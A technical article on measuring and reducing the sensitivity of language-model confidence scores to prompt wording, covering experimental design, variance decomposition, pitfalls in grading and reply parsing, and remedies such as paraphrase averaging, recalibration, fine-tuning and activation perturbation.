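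The test also needs wrong answers, because a method that ignores the answer would otherwise pass. In Kim and Kang's experiment with supplied answers, stated confidence averaged 0.82 for reference answers, 0.76 for plausible wrong answers from another model and 0.18 for correct answers to unrelated questions. The low score for unrelated answers shows that the models took some account of the supplied answer. But reference answers scored only 0.056 higher on average than plausible wrong answers to the same question, and they scored lower in 22% of pairs.

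Two details of their procedure are worth copying. They checked suspicious "wrong" answers by hand, found 26 that were correct, and removed the 69 pairs that contained them. They also supplied correct answers in more than one form. On TriviaQA, the reference answer scored 0.074 higher than the plausible wrong answer, but another accepted form of the same correct answer scored 0.019 lower than the wrong one. If a researcher had supplied only one form, the conclusion could have depended on which form they chose.

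### Changing one part of the prompt, then several

The experiment starts with the prompt that the system will use. The tester then writes four alternatives for each part that can affect the score: the wording of the question, the answer instruction, the confidence request and the scoring context. Some methods have fewer parts; sampling agreement, for example, has no confidence request.

Changing one part at a time requires 17 prompts, the original and 16 alternatives. Running each prompt three times on 300 questions produces 15,300 scores. Testing the parts separately shows which ones matter on their own, but not how their effects combine. In Kim and Kang's experiments with the scoring context, for example, asking for a probability affected the ranking differently depending on the word that opened the reply.

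Crossing all five versions of all four parts would take 625 prompts and 562,500 scores. A smaller design crosses only two versions of each part, the original and the alternative that changed the scores most, which takes 16 prompts and 14,400 scores. New questions are best for this round, because when an alternative is chosen for its large effect, some of that effect is probably due to chance.

A test of wording should change only the wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. A change from numbers to labels, or from short answers to step-by-step reasoning, belongs in a separate experiment because it may justify a change in the score.

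### Do the paraphrases mean the same thing?

Researchers often check paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This check can miss even a reversal of meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get similar embeddings.

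They took 200 medical exam questions and had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each, for instance by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or reordering the sentence. The instructions forbade any change to negation, timing, severity, doses or numbers. The 2,000 candidates then went through three checks:

- Three small models trained to recognize entailment judged whether the original implied the new version and whether the new version implied the original. A candidate passed if at least two of the models said yes in both directions. This left 1,776.
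- Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, judged whether the clinical meaning was exactly the same. They rejected 23.
- A clinician who hadn't seen those judgments reviewed all 1,776, then looked again at the 23 rejected ones and reinstated eight. The final set had 1,761.

The clinician accepted more than 99% of the paraphrases that the entailment models let through, so in one person's judgment, few bad ones remained. But nobody reviewed the 224 candidates that the models removed. If many of these were valid paraphrases that changed the wording more, the final set is an easier test than real users' wording would be. A person should therefore also read a sample of the rejected paraphrases.

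Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give some guidance on how many paraphrases to write in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They combined 30 paraphrases of each question with four answer instructions and five decoding settings, for 600 conditions per question. They labeled each question the model first got wrong by whether any condition produced the correct answer. Labels based on only ten paraphrases already agreed well with those based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.8). Confidence scores might need more or fewer paraphrases, so one should plot the result against the number of paraphrases and see whether it levels off.

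They also checked the paraphrases for hints by comparing the probability of the correct answer after the paraphrase and after the original question, and found almost no difference on average. This check is reasonable for their purpose, but one shouldn't use it to filter paraphrases in a test of confidence. If the probability came from the model under test, the filter would remove the paraphrases that changed its confidence.

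### Fixed answers and new answers

The experiment should test each change of prompt twice, once with the original answer held fixed and once with the model answering again. For verbalized confidence, one can hold the answer fixed by writing it at the start of the model's reply and letting the model add only the number. When Kim and Kang did this with each model's own original answer, 96.9% of the stated confidences were exactly the same as before. For sampling agreement, one can take new samples under the new prompt and count how many agree with the original answer.

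Suppose a model's answer scores 0.80 under the old prompt. Under the new prompt, the model gives a different answer, which scores 0.60, while the original answer would have scored 0.78. The user sees the score drop by 0.20. Only 0.02 of that drop comes from the method scoring the same answer differently. The other 0.18 comes from the change of answer, and that part of the drop may be justified if the new answer is less likely to be correct.

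Running only the second version can also hide a change. Alkaeed and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the model's chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. If a model gives two options 0.55 and 0.45 under one wording and 0.45 and 0.55 under another, its answer changes and its confidence in the original answer falls by 0.10, but its measured confidence stays at 0.55.

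Their results show that paraphrasing can often change whether an answer is correct while changing confidence little on average. Across 16 open models, the average change in confidence was between 0.04 and 0.09, but for 15% to 37% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set, at least one paraphrase changed whether the answer was correct. That share tends to rise with the number of paraphrases, so one can't directly compare this result, from about nine paraphrases per question, with one from a study that used three. Models whose answers changed more often had only slightly larger changes in confidence, if any.

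Their main experiment stored the models' weights in four bits instead of the usual 16 to save memory. LLaMA3.1-8B's share on one question set was 20% with four bits and 12% with 16. One other model's share changed by as much, the remaining six changed less, and two of those six improved with four bits on one set each. Still, the test should use the version of the model that people will use.

### One answer under five prompts

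Suppose a fixed answer gets scores of 0.72, 0.81, 0.55, 0.78 and 0.64 under five equivalent prompts. The mean is 0.70 and the range is 0.26. The standard deviation is 0.095, or 0.106 if one divides by four instead of five to estimate the spread over all prompts of this kind. A system that releases answers scoring at least 0.70 would release this one under three of the five prompts. It would release the answer under all five if the threshold were 0.50, and under none if it were 0.85.

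These numbers don't show that the wording caused the spread. If the method involves any randomness, running one prompt five times would also give different scores. Suppose repeated runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.03. Variances add, so the prompts account for a standard deviation of √(0.106² − 0.03²), or about 0.10, which is nearly all of the spread. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.09, the prompts account for only about 0.06.

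Repeats matter most for sampling agreement and for verbalized confidence with random token choice. Token scores for a fixed answer should have no noise, but in practice they have a little. Kim and Kang found that processing texts in batches made the average scores of identical answers differ by up to 0.010. For Qwen3.5-9B, the scores changed with the padding used to make texts in a batch equally long, so they processed its texts one at a time.

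### Separating the prompt from the question

With many questions, a simple model splits each score into parts. For question $q$, prompt $p$ and repeat $r$:

$$s_{qpr} = \mu + Q_q + P_p + I_{qp} + e_{qpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The question effect $Q_q$ is how far a question tends to score above or below that average, and the prompt effect $P_p$ is how far a prompt raises or lowers scores in general. The interaction $I_{qp}$ is the extra change that a particular prompt causes on a particular question, and $e_{qpr}$ is noise. The approach comes from generalizability theory, which education researchers use to separate errors due to raters, test items and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains.

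The following example has three questions and three prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Question 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Prompt B lowers every score by 0.1. This is a pure prompt effect, so adding 0.1 removes it. Prompt C reverses Prompt A's order by scoring Question 2 above Question 1. Recalibration methods such as Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't undo this, because they never reverse the order of two scores. To match Prompt A, a correction would have to raise Question 1 from 0.6 to 0.9 and lower Question 2 from 0.8 to 0.7. The average scores are misleading here, because Prompt C's is closer than Prompt B's to Prompt A's.

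An interaction can leave the order of the scores unchanged. If another prompt squared every score from Prompt A, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would become 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25. The drops of 0.09, 0.21 and 0.25 differ, so the model above would show an interaction, even though taking square roots restores the original scores exactly. A large interaction is therefore worth rechecking after recalibrating the scores separately under each prompt.

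To estimate the size of the interaction, we compare each actual score with a predicted score, which is the question's average plus the prompt's average minus the overall average. For Question 1 under Prompt C, the predicted score is 0.77 + 0.63 − 0.64 = 0.76 and the actual score is 0.6, a difference of −0.16. The squares of the nine differences add up to 0.058. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives an interaction variance of 0.0144, or a standard deviation of 0.12.

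The variance between questions is the variance of their three averages minus a third of the interaction variance, because each average still contains some interaction. This gives 0.0248 − 0.0048 = 0.0200. The same calculation for prompts gives a value slightly below zero, so we treat it as zero. In this example, the prompts have no detectable general effect, but they change the scores of particular questions.

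Without repeated runs, the 0.0144 also includes noise between runs. In a related experiment, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares scores that different models gave to the same texts, and its remaining variance mixes noise with differences in how models score particular texts. *Brittlebench* (2026) calls its estimate of the variance due to prompts an upper bound because it also includes noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) runs everything three times to separate noise from the other variance. If each score in the table were the average of three runs, and runs of the same prompt had a variance of 0.006, noise would account for 0.006/3 = 0.002 of the 0.0144.

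The variances also give a measure of steadiness that doesn't depend on how widely the scores are spread:

$$\frac{\text{question variance}}{\text{question variance} + \text{interaction variance} + \text{noise variance}} = \frac{0.0200}{0.0200 + 0.0144} = 0.58$$

The 0.0144 already includes the noise. This ratio is roughly the expected correlation between the scores under two prompts. In the example, the three correlations average 0.55. Squeezing all the scores into a narrow range improves P-RB, but it divides all three variances by the same number and so leaves the ratio unchanged. A method whose scores depend only on the question would still get a perfect 1, so the test also needs supplied wrong answers.

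Three questions and three prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate, and adding questions alone won't fix that. Ten thousand questions under three prompts would give a precise result for those three prompts but little information about a fourth. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same argument about benchmarks graded by language models, where some of the error shrinks only if one adds more judges.

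### What each statistic can miss

| Statistic | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within a question | scores that move for the same answer | whether the score moved in the right direction or crossed a threshold |
| Rank correlation | a different order of answers | a shift of all the scores |
| Threshold flips | decisions that change at one threshold | large changes on one side of it, and flips at other thresholds |
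| ECE under each prompt | confidence too high or too low for the accuracy | answers that trade scores with each other |
| AUROC under each prompt | correct answers that no longer outrank wrong ones | a shift of all the scores, or a new order among the correct answers |
| Transfer of a calibration map | a correction that works under only one prompt | a useless score, which may transfer perfectly |
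| Paired bootstrap interval | a difference too large to blame on the choice of questions | how much the result depends on the choice of prompts |

To test whether a calibration map transfers between prompts, one can fit a correction such as isotonic regression to the scores from one prompt, apply it to the scores from another, and compare the resulting Brier score with that of a correction fitted under the second prompt. The correction must be tested on answers that were not used to fit it, so Kim and Kang divided the answers into five parts, fitted the correction on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with ten random divisions. A method that gives every answer a score of 0.6 would show no increase in Brier score from the transfer if accuracy stayed the same, so one should report the Brier score itself as well as the increase.

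Two prompts are usually tested on the same questions, so the interval for the difference between them should account for this pairing. A paired bootstrap draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, to form a sample the size of the test set. It computes the statistic for both prompts on this sample, records the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Kim and Kang used 10,000 repetitions.

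Pairing can make the test much more sensitive. Suppose the scores under both prompts have a standard deviation of 0.2 across 200 questions and a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference in average confidence is 0.020 without pairing but only 0.006 with it, so a real difference of 0.02 would be hard to detect unless the scores were paired. If the test includes several paraphrases or repeats, they should stay with their question in every sample, since ten paraphrases of one question carry much less information than ten questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how to split the variance of a paired difference into the parts due to the questions and to the randomness of the model's answers.

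### When the fault lies in the test

A confidence method can seem fragile because the software fails to read the model's replies. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, one paraphrase of the prompt almost stopped Mistral-7B from giving a readable number. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, the software could extract a confidence score from only one of 500 replies (0.2%). Under three other versions of the prompt, it could read at least 80% of the replies in 12 of 15 combinations of prompt and question set. Averaging over all prompts would have given a rate of 60% to 70% and hidden this failure.

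Researchers should therefore report the share of readable replies for every prompt, and compare prompts only on questions where both gave a readable score. They should also check whether the conclusion depends on the rule for reading replies. When Kim and Kang's software couldn't find the label "Probability:", it took the first number between 0 and 1. This happened for 331 of 19,604 answers, and removing them changed the average shift in the ECE gap only from 0.287 to 0.288. In a second experiment, which asked for percentages, Kim and Kang kept only replies with the label, which left just 26% of Llama-3-8B's answers.

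Grading errors can distort the results even more. Karmakar and Chatterjee's first-character grader made accuracy on ARC-Challenge appear to fall from 0.80 to 0.14 when the prompt asked for reasoning. For a method with an average confidence of 0.80, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would have appeared to grow from zero to 0.66, although nothing was wrong with the answers or the scores. All five models scored below 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing, which was a warning sign.

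They tried two repairs on the same replies. One searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the other added "Final answer:" to the reasoning and made the model choose a letter. On average, the first recovered 94% of the lost accuracy and the second recovered 103%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the text search recovered only 76%, because the model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space. A researcher who changes the form of the replies should read some of them and grade them in two ways.

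Sparse scores cause a different problem, because a small change in them can flip many decisions or none, depending on the threshold. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, Amazon) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on SST-2, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. If a new prompt turned every 95% into 90%, a threshold of 93% would flip more than half of the decisions, while a threshold of 85% would flip none. The experiment should therefore count flips at several thresholds.

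Sparse scores can also distort the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, as Merdjanovska and colleagues showed. The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more of the least confident ones. With sparse scores, it has only a few real points. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next possible threshold rejected 39.7%. Some software joins such points with straight lines, as if every threshold in between were available. Sampling agreement had the largest area of five methods (0.808) when the points were joined with straight lines, but the smallest (0.683) when they were joined with steps. The area for the token score, which has no gaps to fill, was 0.723 either way.

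An extreme case shows how the inflation arises. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system has rejected every answer. If a method gives all answers the same score and 65% are correct, a straight line from 0.65 to 1 has an area of about 0.83 beneath it. This is higher than the area for any of the five methods, although the score contains no information. Drawing the curve in steps instead gives an area of 0.65.

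Refusals can make a method look better or worse without changing any score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, so its ECE is 0.20. A new prompt allows it to say "I don't know". The model now declines 30 questions, 25 of which it had previously got wrong, and gives the same answers to the other 70 with the same confidence. Of those 70, 55 are correct, so the ECE falls to 0.01. On the 70 questions answered under both prompts, the ECE is 0.01 both times, which shows that the scores haven't changed.

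This effect can be large. In the hallucination study by Kim and colleagues, 36% of the questions that the models first got wrong had confidently wrong answers under every condition with the three ordinary instructions. When the researchers added a fourth instruction, to say "I don't know" if uncertain, this share fell to 4%, while the share of questions that never got a correct answer but had at least one expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A test should count refusals as a separate outcome and report them for every prompt. Dropping them without comment changes which questions the test covers, and counting them all as wrong answers fails to distinguish caution from error.

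### What to report

A report on such a test should include the number of prompts and repeats, the method for checking paraphrases, and the shares of unreadable replies and refusals under each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee also recommend stating whether the letter probabilities were divided by their total.

Kim and Kang provide a checklist for comparing verbalized confidence with token scores. In the table below, "the gap" is the difference in ECE between the two methods, averaged over their 20 settings except where noted. They found that the largest and smallest gaps across six reasonable combinations of scoring context and token aggregation differed by 0.336 on average. With AUROC, the better method depended on the combination in 17 of the 20 settings. A reader who doesn't know these choices can't reproduce the comparison or be sure which method would do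 better.

| Choice | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer | a token score tends to favor answers from its own context |
| Scored answer | that the token score and the grade both refer to the model's own answer | scoring the reference answer instead changed the gap by 0.224 in the "Guess:" slot |
| Scoring context | the full prompt, including the chat template, and where the answer starts | the context changed the gap by 0.287 |
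| Token aggregation | how the token probabilities are combined | using only the first token changed the gap by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Correctness rule | the grading rule and the answer format | exact matching changed the gap by 0.181 in the bare context, without TruthfulQA |
| Metrics | a ranking metric such as AUROC beside the ECE | which method has the lower ECE can depend on the accuracy |
| ECE estimator | the formula and the bins | other estimators changed the gap by at most 0.027 |
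| Uncertainty | paired intervals for the gap, naming a better method only where the interval excludes zero | only 8 of the 13 reversals under AUROC met this standard in both contexts |
| Supplied answer, if any | its source and exact wording | another correct form changed stated confidence by 0.114 on TriviaQA |

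## Can confidence be made to depend less on the prompt?

A developer whose confidence scores change with the wording of the prompt has four main options: combine the scores from several wordings, keep one prompt and correct the scores it produces, train the model or a separate predictor to estimate confidence, or compute the score from the model's activations. It is hard to make the scores steadier without making them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

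### Asking in several ways

One remedy is to ask the same question in several wordings and treat disagreement between the answers as uncertainty. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models rewrite each multiple-choice question ten times and answer every version. Some rewritings only swapped in synonyms, while others added detail. They took the most common answer as final and its share of the ten answers as the confidence. The table compares this share with the probability that Mistral-7B gave to its chosen option on the original question.

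| Mistral-7B | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, option probability | 0.742 | 0.252 | 0.503 | 0.741 |
| ARC-Challenge, agreement over expanded questions | 0.602 | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.847 |
| ARC-Easy, option probability | 0.866 | 0.128 | 0.264 | 0.818 |
| ARC-Easy, agreement over synonym versions | 0.753 | 0.045 | 0.297 | 0.931 |

(This Brier score adds up the squared errors of all the options, so it can reach 2.)

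Agreement had the higher AUROC in all nine pairings of a model with a question set, but the worse Brier score in seven of them, because rewriting the questions lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe the typical loss as 5% to 10%, but Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 67% to 41% with expanded questions. They suggest that some rewritings destroyed the meaning of the question.

This also makes the AUROC gain less impressive. If a rewriting garbles a question, the answers scatter and the most common one is often wrong. Such errors are easy to detect from the low agreement, but the model might not have made them on the original question.

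Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, avoid this problem by keeping the answer to the original prompt and using the other prompts only to score it. With $y_0$ for the original answer, $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for the answers to the changed prompts and $s$ for a measure of text similarity, the score is

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the changed prompt and the original, so a paraphrase that is less similar to the original counts for less. In tests on GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two of Google's PaLM 2 models, this roughly halved the ECE compared with earlier methods. The benefit leveled off at about five changed prompts.

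Gao and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, so not all of that benefit comes from the wording. They chose the settings using 30 graded examples. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, five different sets of examples all led to a higher temperature and a changed prompt. They report the correlation between confidence and accuracy (0.67 to 0.69 in these runs) instead of AUROC, so one can't directly compare how well their method and others rank answers.

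### How to combine the wordings

One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows that the way of combining the wordings matters a great deal. GPT-3 had to say whether the rapper Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is younger. It wrongly answered "No" with a probability of 0.92. Four paraphrases produced "Yes" (0.83), "No" (0.97), "Yes" (0.94) and "No" (0.95). There are at least three ways to turn this into a score for the original answer:

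- Two of the four paraphrases agree with it, which gives 0.50.
- The average probability of "No" is 0.61, if "Yes" and "No" share all the probability.
- The average probability of whatever the model answered each time is 0.92.

The last average hides the disagreement completely, because the model has high confidence in whichever answer it gives. Yet *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses a version of this average for models that process images and text. The model answers the original question and each paraphrase afresh, and the score is the average likelihood of those answers. The idea is that an answer based on superficial cues should get unstable likelihoods. In the Jay-Z example the likelihoods stayed stable even though the answer changed, so it is safer to average the confidence in one fixed answer.

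Averaging a model's confidence over reworded prompts can improve calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested this on models that control robots, by rewording each instruction. Calibration error generally fell as the number of rewordings increased. It was lower than with a single instruction for each of the three prompts used to generate the rewordings.

### What averaging can't remove

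Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being correct, and its score under wording $j$ is $p + b + e_j$. The bias $b$ is the same for every question and wording. The error $e_j$ varies from question to question with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors under any two wordings have a correlation $\rho$. The average over $m$ wordings then has a mean squared error of

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big).$$

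Adding wordings shrinks only the last term and leaves the bias unchanged. If the errors are uncorrelated, five wordings remove 80% of their variance, but if the correlation is 0.5, they remove only 40%, and no number of wordings can remove more than half.

But the aim here is to make the score depend less on the prompt, and averaging does this much better. If two developers each average over $m$ different wordings, the shared errors affect both averages equally and cancel out of the difference between them, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/m}$. Here are both quantities for a bias of 0.20, a $\sigma$ of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.5:

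| Wordings averaged | Typical difference between two developers' scores | Typical error in each score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.213 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.212 |

The two developers would then agree on scores that are almost as wrong as before. *REHEARSE* (2025) makes a similar point about repeated sampling, which reduces variation but generally doesn't correct the miscalibration. For the same reason, disagreement between wordings fails to reveal errors when a model persistently gives the same wrong answer, as in the cases Kim and colleagues found.

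Less similar prompts might produce less correlated errors. *DirEAG* (2026) describes SteerConf, which uses prompts that steer the model's confidence up or down and collects an answer and a confidence score from each. This removes the bias only if the upward and downward effects balance.

Gao and colleagues generate all the paraphrases in one request, so using five paraphrases takes seven requests per question instead of one.

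### Fixing the prompt and recalibrating

If the developer controls the prompt, it is often simpler to keep all of it fixed, including the chat template. The developer can then grade a sample of answers produced with that prompt and correct the confidence scores with a method such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression. When accuracy is near 50%, 400 graded answers are enough to estimate it to within about 5 percentage points. Estimating the shape of the correction may take more, and if a new prompt changes the answers, the new ones must be graded too.

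Recalibration can remove a bias that averaging leaves in place, but the fit needs checking. In their 2025 comparison of four prompt styles, Xia and colleagues found that Platt scaling lowered the ECE of Gemma2-27b's token score from 0.445 to 0.282 when the prompt asked for a guess and a probability. A further one-parameter correction lowered it to 0.052. This correction also reduced the ECE under the other three prompts, to between 0.011 and 0.064. The scores were therefore easier to calibrate than the results for Platt scaling alone suggest.

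The correction is specific to one prompt. When Kim and Kang swapped corrections between the bare context and the "Guess:" slot, the Brier score got worse in every setting.

The change in average score explains much of this failure. A token score of 0.15 is typical in the bare context but very low in the "Guess:" slot, where the average is 0.73. A correction fitted in the "Guess:" slot will therefore rate an ordinary answer from the bare context as almost certainly wrong. A correction fitted in the bare context will make the opposite error, rating ordinary answers from the "Guess:" slot as unusually reliable.

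Platt scaling did less damage than isotonic regression when Kim and Kang fitted each method on scores from the bare context and applied it to scores from the "Guess:" slot. This is probably because scores in the bare context barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so the best-fitting S-shaped curve is almost flat. It gives nearly every answer a confidence close to the overall accuracy, which is harmless under another prompt but not very useful.

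A correction might well still work after a smaller edit than this. For token scores, a developer can check without any new grading, by recomputing the scores of the answers already graded under the edited prompt and seeing whether the old correction still fits.

Recalibration doesn't reorder the answers, so it won't help if the confidence scores rank them badly under a new prompt. It also doesn't guarantee that an answer gets the same score under two prompts.

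### Training a model to judge answers

Fine-tuning can improve the ranking as well as the calibration. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to predict whether a proposed answer was correct. They used about 20,000 graded answers from 16 collections of questions, but found that 1,000 were enough to beat methods that involve no training. Each training run took one to three GPU-days.

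One method trains a small set of added weights and penalizes the model for moving far from its original predictions. Adding the penalty lowered the average ECE from 0.30 to 0.11 but raised the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.72, so it mainly improved calibration.

Kapoor and colleagues report that the confidence scores generalize to new types of question and new tasks. This is useful, but a method could generalize in this way and still give different scores to two wordings of the same question.

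In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) address the problem that verbalized confidence depends little on the answer. They start with 4,000 TriviaQA questions, keep those that the model answers correctly, and pair each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This leaves only 1,000 to 2,000 training examples per model.

The model then states its confidence in both answers. With $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for its average confidence in the correct and the wrong answer, two of the quantities that training minimizes are

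$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - (\mu_c - \mu_w)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big|1 - (\mu_c + \mu_w)\big|.$$

If the model gives the correct answer a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8, the first two terms are 0.9 and 0.7. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the terms fall to 0.2 and 0. A third term pushes the two distributions of stated confidence apart, and a fourth preserves the model's ability to answer questions.

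Training used two response formats, letters from A to E and digits from 0 to 9. With these formats, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.69 on MMLU, which was not in the training data. The model therefore learned more than to give high confidence to the answers it was most likely to produce, even though every correct answer in its training data was of that kind.

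Seo and colleagues also tested formats that were absent from training, so their study comes closest of these training studies to testing prompt robustness. The table shows the results when the models stated their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. The last column is the Brier score if every answer were given a confidence equal to the model's accuracy, estimated from its accuracy with the trained formats.

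| | ECE before training | ECE after | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, TriviaQA | 0.275 | 0.062 | 0.154 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9b, MMLU | 0.263 | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.196 | 0.057 | 0.141 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.325 | 0.149 | 0.223 | 0.22 |

Calibration clearly improved in a format the models hadn't practiced. Seo and colleagues don't report AUROC for the new formats, but the Brier scores give a clue. On TriviaQA they are well below those of a constant, so the stated confidence must contain information about which answers are right. On MMLU they are about the same as for a constant, so they provide little evidence of this. The models also improved with percentages and with the words "low", "medium" and "high". (Before training, Gemma's results for percentages are identical to Llama's for words in every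 column, which looks like a copying error.)

A full test of prompt robustness would compare each answer's score across different formats and across reworded questions and instructions.

ADVICE is not clearly the best way to train confidence either. Seo and colleagues compared it with ConfTuner, which trains stated confidence with a form of the Brier score. They report that ADVICE did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on question sets outside the training data, but their results table shows only 16. ConfTuner had a higher AUROC on all three question sets for both Gemma and Mistral.

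### Training across prompts

Newer work trains stated confidence with reinforcement learning. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) uses a reward from an earlier method, RLCR, that combines correctness with a penalty similar to the Brier score. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct and the model states a confidence $c$, the expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

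which is smallest when $c = p$.

Such a reward encourages calibration under the prompts used in training. Training on many wordings would encourage calibration across all of them, but it wouldn't directly require the same answer to get the same score under each wording. One could add a penalty for score differences between wordings. A model could minimize that penalty by giving the same score to every answer, so it would have to be combined with the Brier penalty. The test should use wordings that never appeared in training, because a model might learn to recognize the familiar ones.

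A separate predictor given only the question and the answer can't account for the effect of the instructions on accuracy. Suppose a certain kind of answer is correct 60% of the time under one prompt and 80% under another. A predictor trained on equal numbers of both would score these answers at about 0.70 under either prompt, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. Users couldn't use its scores to identify the less accurate prompt.

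### Perturbing the activations

Instead of changing the prompt, one can change the numbers inside the model and see how easily the answer changes. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, call their version CCPS. For each token of an answer, it takes the final hidden state $H_0$, the list of numbers from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. It then finds the direction $d$ in which the probability of the chosen token falls fastest and takes five steps that way:

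$$H_s = H_0 + \epsilon_s d, \qquad s = 1, \dots, 5.$$

CCPS records how the token probabilities change at each step and how far the state has to move before another token becomes the most likely. A small classifier, trained on graded answers, turns these measurements into a confidence score.

CCPS improved the ability to separate right from wrong answers. On four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and three versions of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it reduced the ECE by about 55% and raised the AUROC by 6 percentage points on average, compared with the best earlier method. It doesn't need repeated answers from the model, but it needs the model's weights, gradients and a large set of graded answers.

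These results don't show that the score survives a change of wording. Every prompt in training and testing contained five worked examples, so the form of the prompt stayed much the same. Steadiness under CCPS's perturbations also may not imply steadiness under rewording. CCPS changes only the final hidden state, which affects only the last step from that state to the token probabilities. Rewording a question affects all the earlier layers and can produce a different $H_0$.

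A model might, for example, answer "Paris" under one wording and "London" under another, both with high confidence. Both answers could withstand a large perturbation, even though which one the model gave depended on the wording. Written reasoning could have a similar effect, since a final answer that just repeats the reasoning's conclusion is hard to change by perturbation, even if the reasoning was wrong.

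Another reason for caution is that SAPLMA, which also reads activations, was the least steady method in the rewording test by Xia and colleagues. CCPS might be steadier because it uses every token of the answer instead of only the last. One could check this by using CCPS to score the same answers under the ten instructions from that test.

### Matching the remedy to the use

For a system with one fixed prompt, recalibration is the natural choice. The developer can pick the method that ranks answers best under that prompt, then correct its scores. Averaging over wordings that the system will never use takes more computation and may not help. It is more important to check the correction again after any edit to the instructions or any new version of the model.

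Many systems instead receive prompts written by their users. The developer can't control how the question is worded but can keep the confidence request the same, for instance by copying the question and answer into a standard prompt for P(True) or by using a trained predictor. The graded answers used for calibration should come from real user prompts. Extra wordings are most useful for answers that score close to the threshold. If a fifth of the answers do, checking only those with five paraphrases raises the average number of requests per question from one to 2.2, compared with seven if the system checks every answer.

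The right balance also depends on how the system uses the scores. Xia and colleagues recommend prioritizing sensitivity to the answer when the system passes doubtful questions to a stronger model. When it chooses among several candidate answers, they recommend both sensitivity and stability.

To compare models, researchers should usually compute the AUROC under each prompt and then average the results. This average measures how well a model does under a typical prompt, and the spread across prompts shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of prompt. Averaging each answer's scores over ten prompts before computing the AUROC instead measures how well a ten-prompt system works. Researchers should test every model on the same prompts and use the same number of graded answers to recalibrate each one. Reporting each model's best result over ten prompts favors models whose results vary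 more, even if their average is no higher.
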